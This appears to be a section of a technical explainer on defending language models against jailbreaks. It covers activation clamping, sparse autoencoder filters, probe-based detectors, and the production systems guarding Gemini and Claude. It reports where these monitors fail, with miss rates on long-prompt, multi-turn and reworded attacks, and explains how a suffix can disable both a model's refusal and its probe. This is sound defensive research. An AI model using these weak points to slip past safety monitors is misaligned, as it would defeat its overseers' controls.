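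### Clamping and removing directions

A developer who controls the running model can also correct a feature's readout directly. Clamping sets a minimum *τ* for the readout along a direction *v* of length 1. If *v*·*h* falls below *τ*, the system replaces the activation *h* with

*h* + (*τ* − *v*·*h*)*v*

If the minimum is 1 and an attack has pushed the readout down to 0.2, the system adds 0.8*v*. The readout at that layer therefore cannot stay below 1, no matter how many small effects the attacker combined.

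*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested clamping in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B along a direction that separates a chatbot's usual assistant persona from other characters it can play. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the best minimum for the clamp was the 25th percentile of the readouts in sample conversations, which reduced harmful replies with little loss of capability. Clamping along a very similar direction, the main direction of variation between personas, prevented fewer harmful replies to prompts that asked the model to play a character.

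Projection removes a direction *v* entirely, replacing *h* with *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*. It can fail when a behaviour depends on several directions, as refusal seems to. If a behaviour depends on the sum of the readouts along *k* perpendicular directions, the attacker's gain under an L2 budget is √*k*, and removing one direction lowers it to √(*k* − 1). The gain falls by 29 percent when there are two directions, but by only 1 percent when there are 50.

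Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, found that an effective defence often had to adjust tens to hundreds of sparse autoencoder features. Their method compares the features active on a harmful request with those active on the same words inside an attack prompt. It then selects the features that shift consistently and moves them back by the average shift. Across four models, this gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than shifting the whole activation by its average difference, especially on types of attack not used to select features. However, making the models safer also made them follow ordinary instructions less reliably.

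The sparse autoencoder defence adds one fixed vector to every activation, because the autoencoder's decoder is linear apart from a constant. The sparse features serve only to choose that vector. Adding it increases the margin an attacker has to overcome but doesn't directly reduce the gain, so an attacker who knows about the defence may need only a somewhat longer perturbation.

### Reconstructing the activation

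A sparse autoencoder can also filter activations while the model runs, if the model continues from the reconstruction instead of the original activation. Suppose the autoencoder activates a feature only when its readout exceeds 0.5. The reconstruction would then remove an attack that raises 100 inactive features by 0.1 each, but not an attack of the same length that raises one feature by 1.

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted existing sparse autoencoders into six open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The median success rate of the greedy coordinate gradient attack fell from 55 to 19 percent, and that of BEAST, an attack that doesn't use gradients, fell from 19 to 10 percent. According to the text, each attack targeted the defended model, but one figure caption describes the same numbers as results for attacks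 transferred from the undefended model, which would be an easier test of the defence.

Sparser reconstructions gave more protection. For Gemma 2 9B, suffixes built on the undefended model worked 0.9 percent of the time when the reconstruction used about 11 active features per token, and 21.2 percent of the time when it used 310. This fits the idea that sparsity removes many small changes, but a very sparse reconstruction also discards information, so the model may have become worse at following any request. The protection also seems to depend on the attack being made up of many small changes. In Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformer, most attacks survived a similar reconstruction.

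### Probes as detectors

A probe can monitor activations without changing them and flag a request when a readout such as "this request is harmful" passes a threshold. The model has already computed the activations, so this takes almost no extra computation. Training the probe may also require few examples of the behaviour it detects. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that, with one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones generally worked better than using equal numbers of each, and that larger models needed fewer positives.

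A linear probe is a linear classifier, so it has the weakness that Goodfellow and colleagues described. Anyone who can alter activations can lower the probe's readout with a small change along the probe's direction. Jain and colleagues cite theoretical work by Tramèr implying that a strong detector should be as hard to build as a robust model.

The angle between a probe's direction and the direction an attack needs determines how much the probe restricts the attacker. At a cosine similarity of 0.2, an attack that leaves the probe's readout unchanged keeps 98 percent of its effect, while at 0.9 it keeps only 44 percent. A probe is therefore most useful when it reads what the model uses to produce the behaviour. An attacker can easily avoid a probe that reads a by-product, even if the probe is very accurate on ordinary data.

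A highly accurate probe may still not make a useful alarm, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a probe with a false-positive rate of 1 percent catches 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms are real. With a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent, about 15 percent are real. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) makes the related argument that a high score in offline tests does not establish that an alarm works.

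### Deployed systems

Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several designs with language models prompted to do the same job. The first two rows give false alarms, and the others give the share of attacks that each detector missed:

| Test set | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
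|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks reworded by a model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The first probe averages its readout over all tokens, so a 100-token attack contributes almost nothing in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. The selected probe instead takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, and it also uses a small neural network. Taking a maximum gives a long harmless prompt more chances to trigger a false alarm. A simpler probe that used the maximum of a moving average missed 1.7 percent of the long attacks but flagged 13.6 percent of long harmless prompts.

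Kramár and colleagues found that using a probe first and sending only the cases it was uncertain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using Flash on everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also supports using probes as a cheap first stage. But Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the defence.

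Anthropic's classifiers look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which relied on synthetic examples of both harmful and harmless requests. Adding harmless examples written from explicit rules made it over 40 percent more robust. It increased computing costs by 23 percent and refused 0.38 percent of production traffic, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, who tested three successors against a later implementation of the original design:

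| System | Relative computing cost | Serious flaws per 1,000 attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe reads every layer as the model replies and smooths its score over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd token does not trigger it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe like this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token on a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent 5.5 percent of exchanges to a second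 classifier, and the system refused 0.05 percent of all exchanges. The false-positive rate is at most 0.05 percent, since some of the refusals may have been correct.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attack attempts, a similar probe for Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4 percent of attacks succeed. The probe almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. People hired to attack the final system spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts. None of them found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The improvement over the earlier designs is less certain than it appears in the table, because one flaw in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand.

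### Adaptive attacks and masked gradients

An attack built for an undefended model is a weak test of a defence. The evaluator must give the attacker the complete defended system and then check that the attack's search still functions, because a defence can stop the search from finding harmful inputs that still work against the model.

Rounding inputs can hide a classifier's gradient without protecting it from many small changes that add up. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. Suppose a system rounds 10,000 input coordinates to the nearest 0.1 before a linear classifier with weights of 1 adds them up. Rounding makes the output flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack can't use it to choose a perturbation. But if an attacker raises every coordinate by 0.02, and the original values are spread evenly between the rounding steps, about 2,000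 coordinates cross to the next step and rise by 0.1 each. The score rises by about 200, the same as it would without rounding.

Randomness can similarly mislead an evaluator by making each measurement of a candidate change noisy. Chen and colleagues ran a 20-token suffix attack on models whose defences randomly altered the prompt, and the models still refused 62 to 88 percent of harmful requests. The researchers doubt that this reflects real robustness, because 20 tokens are enough to change what a prompt means to a detector. A failed attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, which for these defences is far above the lower limit given by a certificate.

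In recent adaptive evaluations, many defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks lost most or nearly all of their robustness when the attacker knew the whole system. Attackers in these tests know more about the system than most users of a commercial chatbot do, so a defence that fails them can still be useful. Jain and colleagues suggested judging defences partly by how much computation they force an attacker to use. They also warned in 2023 that simple filters might look strong only because methods for optimising text were still weak.

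The autoencoder defence is a borderline case of gradient masking. Saiyed and colleagues left the gradients intact, but a gradient search can still miss useful changes that act through inactive features, as it can with saturated ReLU units. BEAST, an attack that doesn't use gradients, also had a lower success rate, which is evidence that masked gradients don't fully explain the defence's effect.

### Several layers of defence

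Suppose two detectors each miss 10 percent of attacks and either one can block a request. If their failures are independent, 1 percent of attacks get past both. If the second detector misses half of the attacks that get past the first, 5 percent get past both. Using two detectors also causes more false alarms than using one, since either can trigger them.

In a cascade, the second detector checks only what the first one flags. This removes false alarms and saves computation, but an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the first stage needs a low threshold. Anthropic's first-stage probe escalates about 110 times as many exchanges as the system finally refuses.

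Adding a layer of defence helps more when it misses different attacks from the existing layers. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. But both were trained on the same synthetic data, so both may miss attacks that the data doesn't cover. A probe also reads the protected model's activations, so a suffix that shifts them could stop the model from refusing and also stop the probe from detecting the attack.

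Gemini's detectors, the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both did worst on attacks reworded by a model, missing 42.5 and 20.7 percent of them respectively. If they failed independently on these prompts, about 9 percent would get past both, but the figure could be as high as 20.7 percent. An adaptive attacker would look for prompts that both miss, so failure rates measured on a fixed set of attacks probably overstate the protection that a second layer adds.
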